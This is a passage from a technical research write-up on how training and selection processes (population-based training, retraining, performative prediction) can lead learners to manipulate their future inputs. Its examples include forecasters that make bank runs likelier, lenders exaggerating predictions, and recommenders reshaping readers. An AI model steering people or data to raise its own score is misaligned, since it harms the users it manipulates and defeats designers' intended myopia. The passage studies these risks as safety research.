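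### Results for Newcomb-like environments

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability q that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability q. Taking one box earns 10q on average, and taking both earns 10q + 5.

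The prisoner's dilemma test has the same structure as Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem. For a learner that cooperates with a constant probability q, cooperating earns q − 1 on average and defecting earns q − 1/2. Adding 1 to both and then multiplying by 10 gives exactly the Newcomb payoffs, with cooperating in place of taking one box.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues' main theorem is that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if its Q-values become accurate and it eventually takes the highest-valued action almost always. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which is the worst policy for average reward. Such a learner can therefore keep taking one box most of the time only if it never settles. The Q-learner's cycle fits this description,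 although the theorem does not strictly apply because the Q-learner explores at a constant rate.

If the learner stops exploring, a weaker condition applies, and always taking one box satisfies it. A learner that happened to be cooperating when exploration ended could therefore keep cooperating indefinitely, because it would never learn that defecting gives a higher reward.

Bell and colleagues also derived conditions on how often a learner can take each action in the long run, even if its policy keeps changing. As exploration fades, two actions can both keep a fixed share of the moves only if each would earn the same if always played. Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, so a lasting split such as 86% to 14% is impossible. The conditions still allow a learner to take one box nearly every time and occasionally switch to two.

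The dilemma differs from Newcomb's problem in that cooperating causes a better state on the next move, whereas taking one box never causes the predictor to fill it. A causal agent that cared enough about the future would also cooperate, so the evidential reading is needed only because the discount factor is zero. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods and environments with hidden states for later work, and the unit test involves both.

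The outcome also depends on how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem if the predictor predicts the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Taking one box then earns more on average, provided the predictor is accurate enough. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran unmodified reinforcement-learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and report that the algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility.

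Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid the difficulty by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for Newcomb-like problems that plans around worst-case expected reward. But evaluating whole policies would be counterproductive for a designer who wants myopia, because always cooperating earns the highest average reward in the unit test.

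## Theory: when selection rewards shaping future inputs

PBT ranks learners on their reward from a single step, but it can still favour learners that give up immediate reward. One part of the reward on that step depends on the learner's latest move, and the other depends on the state in which the learner made it. If each learner has its own environment, its previous move set that state, so cooperative learners tend to be in good states when PBT scores them. This advantage can exceed the reward they lose by cooperating.

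### The covariance condition

Krueger and colleagues explain this mechanism in words, but a short derivation shows how strong the link between policy and state must be. Suppose learner i cooperates with probability qᵢ, and the policy that set its current state cooperated with probability q̃ᵢ. Its expected reward on the scored step is

E[Rᵢ] = q̃ᵢ + βqᵢ − 1/2

If the learner has its own environment and its policy has not changed since its last move, q̃ᵢ equals qᵢ and the expected reward is (1 + β)qᵢ − 1/2. With β = −1/2, this reward rises by 1/2 for each unit of qᵢ. But the inner loop treats the state as fixed, so its gradient is β, or −1/2.

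For an outer loop that compares learners, the relevant quantity is the covariance between reward and q, which is positive when more cooperative learners tend to earn more. Since the constant −1/2 drops out,

Cov(R, q) = Cov(q̃, q) + β·Var(q) = (ρ + β)·Var(q)

where ρ = Cov(q̃, q)/Var(q). This ratio is the assortment, which measures how strongly the policy that shaped the current state resembles the policy now being scored. If one learner is ten percentage points more cooperative than another, the policy that set its state was, on average, 10ρ points more cooperative. Assortment is 1 when every learner meets only the results of its own unchanged policy, and 0 when a learner's policy is unrelated to the state it meets. With β = −1/2, more cooperative learners earn more on average when ρ exceeds 1/2.

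The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, turns this covariance into a change in the population. In the form given by van Veelen (2025) in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, with q as the trait, it is

w̄·Δq̄ = Cov(w, q) + E(w·Δq)

Here w is the number of copies a learner leaves, and w̄ and q̄ are the averages of w and q. The covariance term is the effect of selection. If the number of copies rises in proportion to reward, this term is proportional to (ρ + β)·Var(q). The last term covers differences between a parent and its copies. Biologists often set it to zero, but here it includes the effect of the inner loop, which trains every copy for T steps before the next comparison.

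At q = 1/2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the average REINFORCE update lowers q by about 0.0003, so a hundred steps at that rate lower it by about 0.03. This gradual decline made cooperation rarer at long intervals.

*Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* (Lehtonen and Otsuka, 2023) derives a similar equation for biological traits, assuming a very large population, small differences in the trait and faithful inheritance. The derivation here relies on similar assumptions, but it doesn't need small differences because the expected reward is linear in q. It still needs a large population because the covariance describes an average, and a single round of copying among ten learners can easily shift their average q in the opposite direction.

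Policies must also change slowly relative to how much they differ between learners, or a learner's previous policy will poorly predict its present one. The unit tests used learning rates as high as 1, at which one update can move the parameter θ by nearly 1, about the standard deviation of its starting values. ρ may therefore be well below 1 for the fastest learners.

### What changes when PBT copies by rank

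PBT replaces the bottom fifth of learners with copies of the top fifth, rather than copying in proportion to reward, so the condition on ρ gives the direction of selection only approximately. In a hypothetical population that illustrates the ranking, half the learners cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Each learner either keeps its own environment or moves at every step to one that a random learner has just left. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues tested, relies on a similar rotation.

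| Last two moves in the environment | Reward | Own environment, q = 0.9 | Own environment, q = 0.1 | Random environment, q = 0.9 | Random environment, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 1/2 | 9% | 9% | 5% | 45% |
| Cooperate, then cooperate | 0 | 81% | 1% | 45% | 5% |
| Defect, then defect | −1/2 | 1% | 81% | 5% | 45% |
| Defect, then cooperate | −1 | 9% | 9% | 45% | 5% |

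When learners keep their environments, the highest and lowest rewards are equally common in both groups, so the difference comes from the middle rows. PBT fills the rest of its top fifth with learners that earned 0, nearly all cooperative, and the rest of its bottom fifth with learners that earned −1/2, nearly all uncooperative. If it breaks ties at random, one round raises the cooperative share from 50% to about 61%. When learners move to random environments, the top fifth consists mainly of defectors that arrived in a good state, and the cooperative share falls to 34%.

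Ranking can also remove the selection pressure. If each learner had already set its own state, about 21% of the untrained learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments would earn 1/2, and another 21% would earn −1. The top fifth would then consist entirely of learners that earned 1/2, and the bottom fifth of learners that earned −1. A learner has the same chance, q(1 − q), of earning each of these rewards, so both groups contain the same mix of policies. Copying therefore has no average effect on cooperation, even though ρ is 1 and the covariance between reward and q is positive.

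The pressure appears once most policies strongly favor one action. Suppose the inner loop has trained 99% of learners to defect 90% of the time, while 1% still cooperate 90% of the time. A reward of 0 now puts a learner in the top fifth, so the few remaining cooperators are easier to distinguish, and one round of PBT raises their share from 1% to about 1.8%.

These figures assume that each policy has made at least one move in its environment before the move that PBT scores. At T = 1, this assumption fails for fresh copies, because PBT scores a copy on its first move, in the state its predecessor left. In the half-and-half population, this lowers ρ from 1 at the first comparison to about 0.89 at the second. Without an inner loop, cooperation still spreads over three rounds, from 50% to 61%, 66% and then 75%.

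### A lone defector at T = 1

Krueger and colleagues use a smaller example to explain how cooperation can persist at T = 1. With no inner loop, five learners always cooperate and earn 0 per step until one of them, A1, switches to defecting. PBT replaces 20% of the learners each round, which here is one learner. Krueger and colleagues work through the first two steps and then write that "the cycle repeats", but continuing the example by hand with the same reward table gives a different result.

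| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Replacement after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 copied over A2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 copied over A1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator copied over A1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator copied over A1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator copied over A2 |
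| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator copied over A2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No change in behaviour |

At the third step, both defectors are in environments where the last move was defection. They earn −1/2 each, less than the cooperators, so PBT starts replacing them. Defection disappears after the fifth comparison and cannot return without another mutation. The corrected example therefore supports the paper's conclusion more strongly than the original did.

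In larger populations the cycle can repeat for some time, but defection still doesn't spread. Suppose PBT copies each learner in the top fifth once, over a random member of the bottom fifth. A defector that has just entered a cooperator's environment earns 1/2, and PBT copies it into another environment. On the next step the original defector earns −1/2, and a cooperator usually replaces it. So there are about two defectors at any time, one with the highest reward and one with a low reward. Defectors die out when PBT copies the successful one over the unsuccessful one, because defection has already lowered the reward available in both environments. On average, this happens after about 20 rounds in a population of 100 and about 200 rounds in a population of 1,000.

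The example explains how cooperation survives at T = 1, but not how it begins. A lone cooperator among defectors makes its first cooperative move right after a defection and earns −1, the lowest possible reward, so PBT replaces it immediately. At T = 2, PBT would score the cooperator's second cooperative move, which earns 0, the highest reward in the population. In the experiments, cooperators did not have to arise this way, because the learners started with varied policies and random initial states.

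### Hamilton's rule and environments that outlast their makers

Biologists have long used the same condition to explain altruism. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a costly helpful trait when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper and r is their genetic relatedness. For traits with independent, additive effects, van Veelen derives the change in the average trait as (rb − c) times the trait's variance, divided by average fitness. Setting b = 1, c = 1/2 and r = ρ gives the condition for the prisoner's dilemma test, where the recipient is a later version of the learner itself. The rule can be used this way because, according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its general form covers correlations from any cause, not only kinship.

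The closest biological parallel is help that passes through the environment to later generations. Lehtonen and Otsuka discuss a model in which organisms live in small groups and most offspring stay where they were born. An organism's surroundings partly depend on what its ancestors did, so selection can favour traits that improve those surroundings for descendants. When the organisms that inherit the surroundings are unrelated to those that shaped them, selection is short-sighted, and competition often degrades the environment everyone depends on. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, by Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), extends this to traits whose effects spread through space and time. The selection pressure is the sum of an organism's effects on the fitness of all future individuals, each weighted by relatedness. In a randomly mixing population,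 relatedness is zero, so effects on future individuals have zero weight.

Relatedness can also be negative, meaning the recipient is less similar to the actor than a randomly chosen member of the population. Mullon and colleagues found that selection then readily favours actors that reduce their own fitness to harm others who live later, even after the actor's death. A weak form of this would occur in PBT if every learner inherited its state from a random other member. A learner with above-average q would then, on average, follow a predecessor with slightly below-average q, and ρ would be −1/(n − 1) in a population of n. For ten learners that is about −0.11, so selection would push towards defection a little harder than the inner loop's gradient does.

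Experiments with evolving robots support the link between relatedness and costly help. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, 100 simulated robots evolved for 500 generations without memory of past events. In all ten runs of each condition, robots that always worked with a clone evolved high rates of helping, while robots that worked with random partners helped very little, less than they would have by chance. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that the rule always predicted the outcome accurately in its robots, although their genes violated several assumptions usually attached to it. Because the robots helped contemporaries instead of their own later selves, these experiments test the role of relatedness but not how benefits pass through time.

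Van Veelen warns that the general form of the rule is true by construction for any data, so its truth is no evidence that b and c are real, stable effects. If the assumed model is too simple, the estimated values change with the make-up of the population. This happens in PBT, where b is always 1 and c is always 1/2 in terms of reward, but copying by rank makes their effect on the number of copies vary with the other learners' scores. The rule therefore describes the reward structure of the unit test well, but predicts less accurately how fast PBT will change the population.

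It also extends to other costs and benefits. In the supervised unit test, keeping the second prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss and removes σ² from the next step's loss, so the condition is ρσ² > 0.25. Longer-lasting benefits lower the threshold. If a manipulative action brings a benefit b on each of the next L steps, and the policy stays the same throughout, the score on any one step includes the effects of L earlier actions, so the condition becomes ρLb > c. A recommender that loses one click now and gains half a click in each of the next ten rounds would need a ρ above 0.2.

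### Ofer's argument and its withdrawal

In 2019, two people debated whether evolutionary algorithms produce non-myopic models, and their conclusion seems to contradict the PBT result. The debate began in the comments on Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency*, where Ofer suggested that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce non-myopic models if run for long enough, because a parameter value that lowers future losses is more likely to survive into the final model.

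Ofer later gave an example in which a model predicts labels one after another. The first round's labels are random, so no model can predict them better than chance. But if one of the model's parameters, θ₈, is large, its first-round predictions make the second round's labels easier to predict. The parameter has no direct effect on the second round's predictions. Gradient descent creates no pressure to increase θ₈, because θ₈ never improves the prediction on the round being scored. Ofer argued that an evolutionary algorithm would increase it, because models with a large θ₈ would do better in the second round.

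Demski asked why those models in particular would do better. He pictured a population of models that all predict the same sequence of labels, with the system averaging their predictions. If many of them have a large θ₈, the next label becomes easier to predict for every model, including those with a small θ₈. Models with a large θ₈ gain no advantage over the rest, so the algorithm is no more likely to copy them. Ofer agreed, called the example confused and withdrew the argument.

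The covariance condition shows that Demski was right about his setup and that the PBT result is also correct. In Demski's population, every model faces the same state at the same time, so the state cannot vary with a model's own policy and ρ is exactly 0. Selection therefore removes manipulation that lowers a model's performance relative to the others, and it neither favors nor removes manipulation that has no such effect, as in Ofer's example. In the unit tests, each learner had its own environment, so ρ was close to 1 and the benefit went back to the learner that had produced it. Ofer's original conclusion would hold if each model in the population had a separate stream of labels that only its own predictions affected.

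Ofer traced the mistake to an earlier argument about a theoretical algorithm that trains a single model. After each episode, the algorithm keeps the model if it succeeded and otherwise replaces all its parameters with random ones. If it runs long enough, it should end with a model that succeeds in every later episode, provided that one exists. In the prisoner's dilemma test, for example, the algorithm could choose at random between always cooperating and always defecting, with any reward of at least 0 counting as a success. A defector can succeed once, after a cooperative move, but then fails on its next move. A cooperator that starts after a cooperative move earns 0 forever, so the algorithm eventually settles on cooperation. No other model affects the environment, unlike in Demski's population.

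Many real arrangements lie between these extremes. Suppose a fraction m of the effects on a learner's current state comes from its own past behaviour, and the rest comes from the population as a whole. Then ρ equals m. For example, if there are twenty recommenders, and each has shaped 30% of its visitors' habits by itself while all twenty have shaped the rest equally, ρ is 0.3. This is too low for selection to favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma test, but high enough for it to favour the recommender that loses one click and gains ten half-clicks.

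### Free riders inside a single learner

In his reply to Ofer, Demski applied an argument about gradient descent that he had already made in his essay. Suppose a neural network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next question much easier. The update after the first question weakens the parts of the network that caused the worse answer. The update after the second strengthens the parts that took advantage of the easier question, which need not be the parts that made it easier. Demski compares the other parts that can give the easy answer to parasites, because the second update strengthens them although the first did not weaken them. The manipulative part may not regain enough from the second update to make up for the first, so it shrinks. The supervised unit test is a very small version of this, because the parameter that makes the next target easier gets no credit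 for doing so.

A commenter attributed this to the assumption that training examples are independent. Demski answered that the same argument applies to Solomonoff induction, which makes no such assumption. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more initial weight, and then multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to what happened. It does not record which hypothesis most influenced a prediction, so if a manipulative hypothesis with most of the weight sacrifices some accuracy to make the world easier to predict, a minor hypothesis benefits equally without that sacrifice.

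This can happen quickly. Suppose the manipulator starts with 99% of the weight and the free rider with 1%. In each cycle, the manipulator gives the first outcome a probability of 0.4 to make the second one easy to predict, while the free rider gives the first outcome 0.5. Both then give the second outcome a probability of 0.9. The ratio of the free rider's weight to the manipulator's grows by a factor of 1.25 per cycle, so the free rider has more weight after 21 cycles. The manipulation may stop long before the manipulator disappears, because the manipulator may have too little weight to change the combined prediction.

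The argument fails if the manipulator can keep the benefit to itself. Demski later described a hypothesis that influences people through a system's diagnostic logs. It would gain weight relative to its rivals by bringing about an event that only it had predicted, whereas making the world more predictable in general would help them as much as itself. Selection could then favour manipulation even in a shared environment, and the world would become harder for the system as a whole to predict.

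Demski also named a possible exception within neural networks, involving inner optimizers, which are parts of a trained network that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. If one coherent inner optimizer both prepares the easy question and answers it, all the updates go through it. Other parts of the network may have too little information about its strategy to take advantage of it. Training could then keep strengthening the inner optimizer instead of replacing it with more myopic alternatives.

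Coherence alone would not be enough. The REINFORCE learner in the prisoner's dilemma test has only one parameter, so every update changes the same structure, yet it learns to defect because it receives the benefit of an earlier cooperative move whatever it does next. The exception applies only if taking advantage of the prepared state requires a skill that the manipulating structure has and others lack. Updates that improve this skill must also strengthen the tendency to manipulate by more than the immediate loss of reward weakens it. Demski described the essay as very rough intuitions, and it gives no example of a network in which this happens.

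The free-rider argument is also mainly about where training eventually leads. A commenter objected that learning might favour non-myopic models at first because they are simpler than models that ignore some of their own effects. Demski accepted that manipulative models could be common in practice for this reason, but maintained that they would lose in the long run if training penalised manipulation. The timing depends on when a competitor appears that can use the easier inputs without helping to create them.

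## Theory: retraining on data that react to predictions

A model can also reshape its own data when its operators only retrain it on recent data, without anyone ranking or copying models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this situation. D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that appears after the operators deploy a model with parameters θ. This distribution changes with θ in performative prediction, unlike in ordinary supervised learning. For example, a bank may charge higher interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

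Once the data depend on the model, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model produces. It is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss would be on the data that other model would produce. Operators can check stability with the data they already have, but to check optimality they would have to know how people would react to every other model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, compares stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model even if a better one exists.

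### A lender whose predictions affect repayment

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) recasts as loan repayment. Applicants belong to one of two groups, X = 1 or X = −1, and the bank predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θX. Suppose the true probability is 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X. The first 0.2 reflects a difference between the groups that exists regardless of the bank's model, and the second is the strength of the reaction to the model.

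The loss is the squared error. On any fixed data, the best θ equals the true slope, so a stable model must satisfy θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. Once we account for the data's reaction to θ, the expected loss is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| | Stable model (θ = 0.25) | Optimal model (θ = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted repayment, X = 1 | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual repayment, X = 1 | 75% | 76.7% |
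| Loss on its own data | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |
| Loss on the stable model's data | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |

The optimal model overstates the stronger group's chance of repaying by 6.7 percentage points, yet it has the lower loss. Its exaggerated predictions push the two groups' repayment rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when their probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%. In the weaker group, 23.3% of borrowers repay instead of 25%.

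Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the loss learning (fitting the current data better) and steering (moving the data somewhere more favourable). Here, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the existing data by 0.0069, and the borrowers' reaction then lowers the loss by 0.0111.

Retraining optimizes only the fit to existing data. If the bank deployed the optimal model and then repeatedly retrained it on the resulting data, θ would fall from 0.333 to 0.267, then to 0.253, approaching 0.25.

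### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least a as the parameters change. It must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most b per unit of change in the parameters or the data. The data must not be too sensitive to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution may move by at most kd, measured by how much probability has to shift and how far.

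Retraining converges if k is less than a/b, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most kb/a. For the lender, a and b are both 2 and k is 0.2, so each round removes four-fifths of the distance. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248.

They also show that the distance between any stable point and any optimal one is at most 2Lk/a, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The two points are therefore close when people react weakly or the loss curves strongly. The bound can be loose. For the lender, with θ between 0 and 1, it is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083. The bound also doesn't apply when the loss has no curvature. In the prisoner's dilemma test, for example, expected reward is a linear function of the probability of cooperating, and the stable policy (always defect) and the optimal one (always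 cooperate) are at opposite extremes.

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts 1/2 or more, and always 1 when it predicts less. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Outcomes also jump at thresholds in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites school data from Wisconsin in which graduation rates jump at the predicted risk that triggers extra help.

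Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally intractable. Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the operators choose at random among several models. They use learners with no regret, whose average loss eventually matches that of the best single model on the same data. A random choice among the models such a learner has produced is approximately stable, however people react. In the alternating example, gradient descent with small steps stays near 1/2 and the two outcomes occur about equally often, so no fixed prediction would have done much better on those data.

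These results assume that operators see all outcomes. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from applicants it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on such partial data can undermine convergence to a stable point.

### Retraining and selection compared

Retraining acts like a myopic inner loop because each round improves the fit to existing data and does not reward changing the data. In the supervised unit test, gradient descent accordingly goes to the stable point, (0, 0), while PBT can push the second prediction above 0.5, where the long-run loss is lower.

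A process that compares deployed models by the loss they actually incur can favour the optimal model, but this depends on whose reactions each model's score includes. Suppose a share ρ of the reaction in a lender's data comes from its own model and the rest comes from the average model in the population, so that ρ is the assortment from the previous section. Selection then settles at

θ = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2(1 + ρ))

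If all the lenders share the same borrowers, ρ is 0 and θ is 0.25, the stable point. If each has its own borrowers, ρ is 1 and θ is 1/3, the optimal point. At ρ = 0.5, θ is about 0.286. Any positive ρ therefore produces some steering, whereas steering in the prisoner's dilemma test required ρ above 1/2. The results differ because a very small move away from the lender's stable point barely reduces current accuracy.

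Selection also needs enough data to detect the benefit. The two models' losses differ by only 0.0042, and it would take about 29,000 loans per model for that difference to reach twice its standard error, so a weak outer loop could easily miss it.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that drivers may respond to a navigation system within hours, while borrowers may take years to adapt to a lending model. If the bank compares two new models before borrowers react, it scores both on data shaped by the previous model. If that was the stable model, the stable model wins, as the last row of the table shows. If the bank waited longer, the optimal model would win. Longer intervals made the unit tests safer, but they can have the opposite effect when people react slowly.

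The basic theory leaves out this delay and assumes that the data depend only on the current model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a "stateful" version in which the next distribution depends on both the model and the current distribution. This version fits the news recommender better, because the recommender's present readers reflect its whole history.

Krueger regards ADS as somewhat more general than performative prediction because it also covers systems that do something other than predict. The main difference, in his view, is that he studies the incentive to cause a shift and which learners follow it, a subject he thought researchers in performative prediction were approaching only slowly. The difference in scope has since narrowed, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions of performative prediction to reinforcement learning and to generative models trained on their own output.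 The difference in emphasis still matters because much of the work on performative prediction treats a lower loss after deployment as the goal, even if the model achieves it by steering people.

### Stop-gradients and self-fulfilling predictions

*Partial Agency* describes two channels through which a network's weights affect its loss: the quality of each prediction and the effect of predictions on the data. Supervised learning optimises only through the first channel. Programmers can impose the same restriction with a stop-gradient, an instruction that leaves a number unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

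*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) applies this to an AI that forecasts events its forecasts can influence. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the AI announces probability p. The AI's score is strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast earns the highest expected score when forecasts have no influence. With a stop-gradient on f(p), the AI has no reason to change its forecast if and only if f(p) = p. Such a forecast is a fixed point, and it is accurate even after people have reacted to it.

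There may be several fixed points, and some may be much worse than others. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, and

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeated retraining leads to 10% from any initial forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. Both of these final forecasts are accurate, but one of them probably causes the bank to fail.

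An AI that maximised its expected score, including the effect of its forecast, would forecast that a bank run is certain if it were scored by the quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule. That forecast would make the true probability of a run 94.6% and give an expected score of 0.892, compared with 0.844 for the best low forecast, about 3%. The AI would therefore make a bank run likely and also overstate its probability.

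Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, score-maximising forecasts strictly between 0 and 1 are almost never fixed points. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, but the rule must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. No rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

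The training method also affects which kind of forecast a model learns to make. According to Treutlein and Hudson, ordinary gradient training holds each observed outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, so it leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. A policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE would instead strengthen whichever forecasts had scored well. Those scores reflect people's reactions to the forecasts, so the method would search for the optimal forecast.

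An AI can learn to steer people even with a discount factor of zero if they react before it receives its score, because the benefit of steering them is then part of the immediate reward. In the prisoner's dilemma test, REINFORCE remained myopic because the benefit of cooperating arrived one step later. A zero discount factor blocks only delayed benefits, but a stop-gradient can keep a forecast's effect on events out of the gradient whenever that effect occurs.

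Treutlein and Hudson also warn that an outer loop can bypass a stop-gradient. If a search ranks learning algorithms by their total loss over an episode, it should favor algorithms that account for the effects of their forecasts. They cite Krueger and colleagues for this risk and report no experiment of their own. They still prefer AIs with stop-gradients, because these report their true beliefs and do not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They think the safest AI would forecast only things it can't influence.

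### Methods that look for optimal points

Several methods in performative prediction deliberately search for the point that Krueger would want a myopic learner not to find. The simplest deploys slightly different models, measures each one's loss, and moves towards those with lower loss. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also describes performative gradient descent, which estimates how changes to the model would affect the loss, including through their effect on the data.

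Small steps can lead to a poor solution, because the loss after deployment can have several low points even when the ordinary loss is strongly convex. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more global method. After deploying one model, operators can calculate any other model's loss on the resulting data, and a limit on how strongly people react bounds how much lower that loss could be if the other model were deployed. For instance, a lending model with θ = 1 would have a loss of 0.75 on the stable model's data. People's reactions could lower this by at most 0.3, so the bank can rule the model out without deploying it.

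Evidence from real populations is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded how a real population's data change across a range of deployed models. Collecting such data could be expensive or unethical. Experiments therefore simulate the population's reactions, sometimes using real datasets as a starting point, and can't show how much a deployed system would gain by steering its future data.

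The gain also depends on how much influence the operator has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its participants' data through the actions available to it. Under suitable conditions, the most a firm can gain by steering is proportional to this power, and a firm with none can only learn. In a simple market model, personalised predictions increase a firm's power, while two firms offering interchangeable services have none because users can switch. A dominant recommender would therefore have more to gain from steering its readers than one whose readers could easily switch to an equivalent service.

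## Simulations of news recommendation

The learners in the unit tests had only one or two parameters, and honest behaviour had no side effects. A real recommender has many more parameters, and even its honest recommendations change its readership. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site to see whether PBT would still increase shift under these conditions. Recommenders trained with PBT became accurate sooner and changed their readers more, but the evidence that selection caused the extra change is weaker than in the unit tests.

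### The simulated site

The site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type x has a loyalty g(x), which determines how often it visits, and an interest W(x, y) in each type of article y. A time step runs as follows:

1. A visitor arrives. The chance that the visitor belongs to type x is proportional to exp(g(x)).
2. The recommender sees the visitor's type, estimates how likely the visitor is to click each type of article, and draws the top article, ŷ, from those probabilities.
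3. The visitor clicks an article y, with probability proportional to exp(W(x, y)).
4. The recommender trains on the click, as in ordinary supervised learning.
5. The loyalty and interests of that reader type change:

g(x) ← g(x) + α₁·W(x, ŷ)

W(x, ŷ) ← W(x, ŷ) + α₂

The simulator then rescales the type's ten interests so their squares add up to 1. The first update produces covariate shift and the second concept shift. Krueger and colleagues set α₁ to 0.03 and α₂ to 0.003.

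Suppose all loyalties are 0, so each type makes up 10% of visits. A visitor arrives, and the recommender puts a sports article at the top. The visitor's type has an interest of 0.6 in sport and about 0.27 in each other topic, so the visitor clicks on sport with a probability of about 13%. Whatever they click, their type's loyalty rises by 0.018, which raises its share of visits to 10.16%. The type's interest in sport rises to 0.602 after rescaling, and its other interests shrink slightly. If its interest in sport had been negative, its loyalty would have fallen.

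These small changes compound, because a type that visits more often has more chances to gain loyalty. If one type always saw an article in which its interest was 1, and the other types' loyalties stayed at 0, its share would take about 340 steps to grow from 10% to 50%, but only about 130 more to reach 95%.

The recommender is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Each run trained 20 recommenders, each on its own copy of the site with the same initial readers. In the runs with PBT, the outer loop compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps and copied the best over the worst. It didn't adjust any hyperparameters, so any effect of PBT had to come from copying. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

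### Results

With PBT, accuracy rose faster, and the user base and readers' interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Context swapping, which had worked in the unit tests, did not noticeably reduce these changes.

Krueger and colleagues measured how much a reader type's interests had changed by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the type's original and current interests. It is 0 if the relative strengths of the interests are unchanged, and 1 if the two sets of interests are at right angles. For example, a type that starts out equally interested in everything would need to see the same kind of article about 380 times for its interest in that kind to reach 0.9, and the cosine distance would then be about 0.3.

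They measured change in the user base with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is a type's current share of visits and q its original share, the divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all types. It is 0 if nothing has changed and about 2.3 if ten equally common types have been reduced to one. Once nearly all visits come from one type, the divergence can barely rise further, so it is better for showing how fast the user base changed than which method changed it more in the end.

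### Whether accuracy alone explains the shift

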